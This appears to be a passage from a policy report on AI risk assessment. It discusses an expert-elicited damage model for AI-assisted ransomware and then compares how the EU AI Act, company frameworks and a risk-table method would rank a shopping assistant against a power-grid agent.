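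One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small companies. Nine security experts estimated how its factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve test tasks of a given difficulty. They revised their estimates after a discussion, and a simulation combined the revised estimates into a range of possible damage. The range was much wider for future AI than for the systems of late 2025. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. Running a similar exercise at that price for each of the VA's 215 high-impact uses would cost about $2.2 million, though finding enough experts might be harder than funding the work.

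The model's damage estimate depended much more on performance in finding real software flaws than on performance in a set of security puzzles, so better data on finding flaws would improve the estimate more. Knowing which data to improve is useful even if the dollar total is wrong, and the 1975 reactor study brought the same kind of benefit.

The total is doubtful, partly because SaferAI hasn't yet compared the model with records of real attacks. The model also assumes that defences stay the same, although defenders use AI too. It treats the factors as independent, but a higher success rate would probably attract more attackers, in which case the estimate is too low. Its figure for current attackers is out of date because it treats the AI of late 2025 as the state of the art.

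### The shopping assistant and the grid agent under each approach

The shopping assistant has ten times the expected loss of the grid agent, but none of the existing approaches would clearly rank it first:

| Approach | Shopping assistant: 4 million errors of $5 a year | Grid agent: 1 in 5,000 chance a year of a $10 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not on the high-risk list | High-risk if it is a safety component of the electricity supply |
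| Company frameworks | Harm too small to be covered | Covered only through the general capabilities of the model |
| Wisakanto and colleagues' method | Below the scale for one error, level 4 for a year's errors together | Level 4 |

The grid agent ranks first under the Act, which leaves the overcharging to consumer law. Company frameworks apply to models rather than deployments, so they would give no reason to treat the two systems differently if both used the same model. The risk table leaves out the assistant if the assessor counts one error as the event, as a provider who wanted a low score would, and ranks it level with the grid agent if the assessor counts a year's errors.

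The result under the Act can also depend on how the provider describes the product. The European Union's July amendments define a safety function by its intended purpose, which must be to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only to improve performance or efficiency don't have a safety function. A provider that sells the grid agent purely as a way to save fuel could therefore argue more strongly that the agent isn't a safety component, even though it could cause the same $10 billion blackout.
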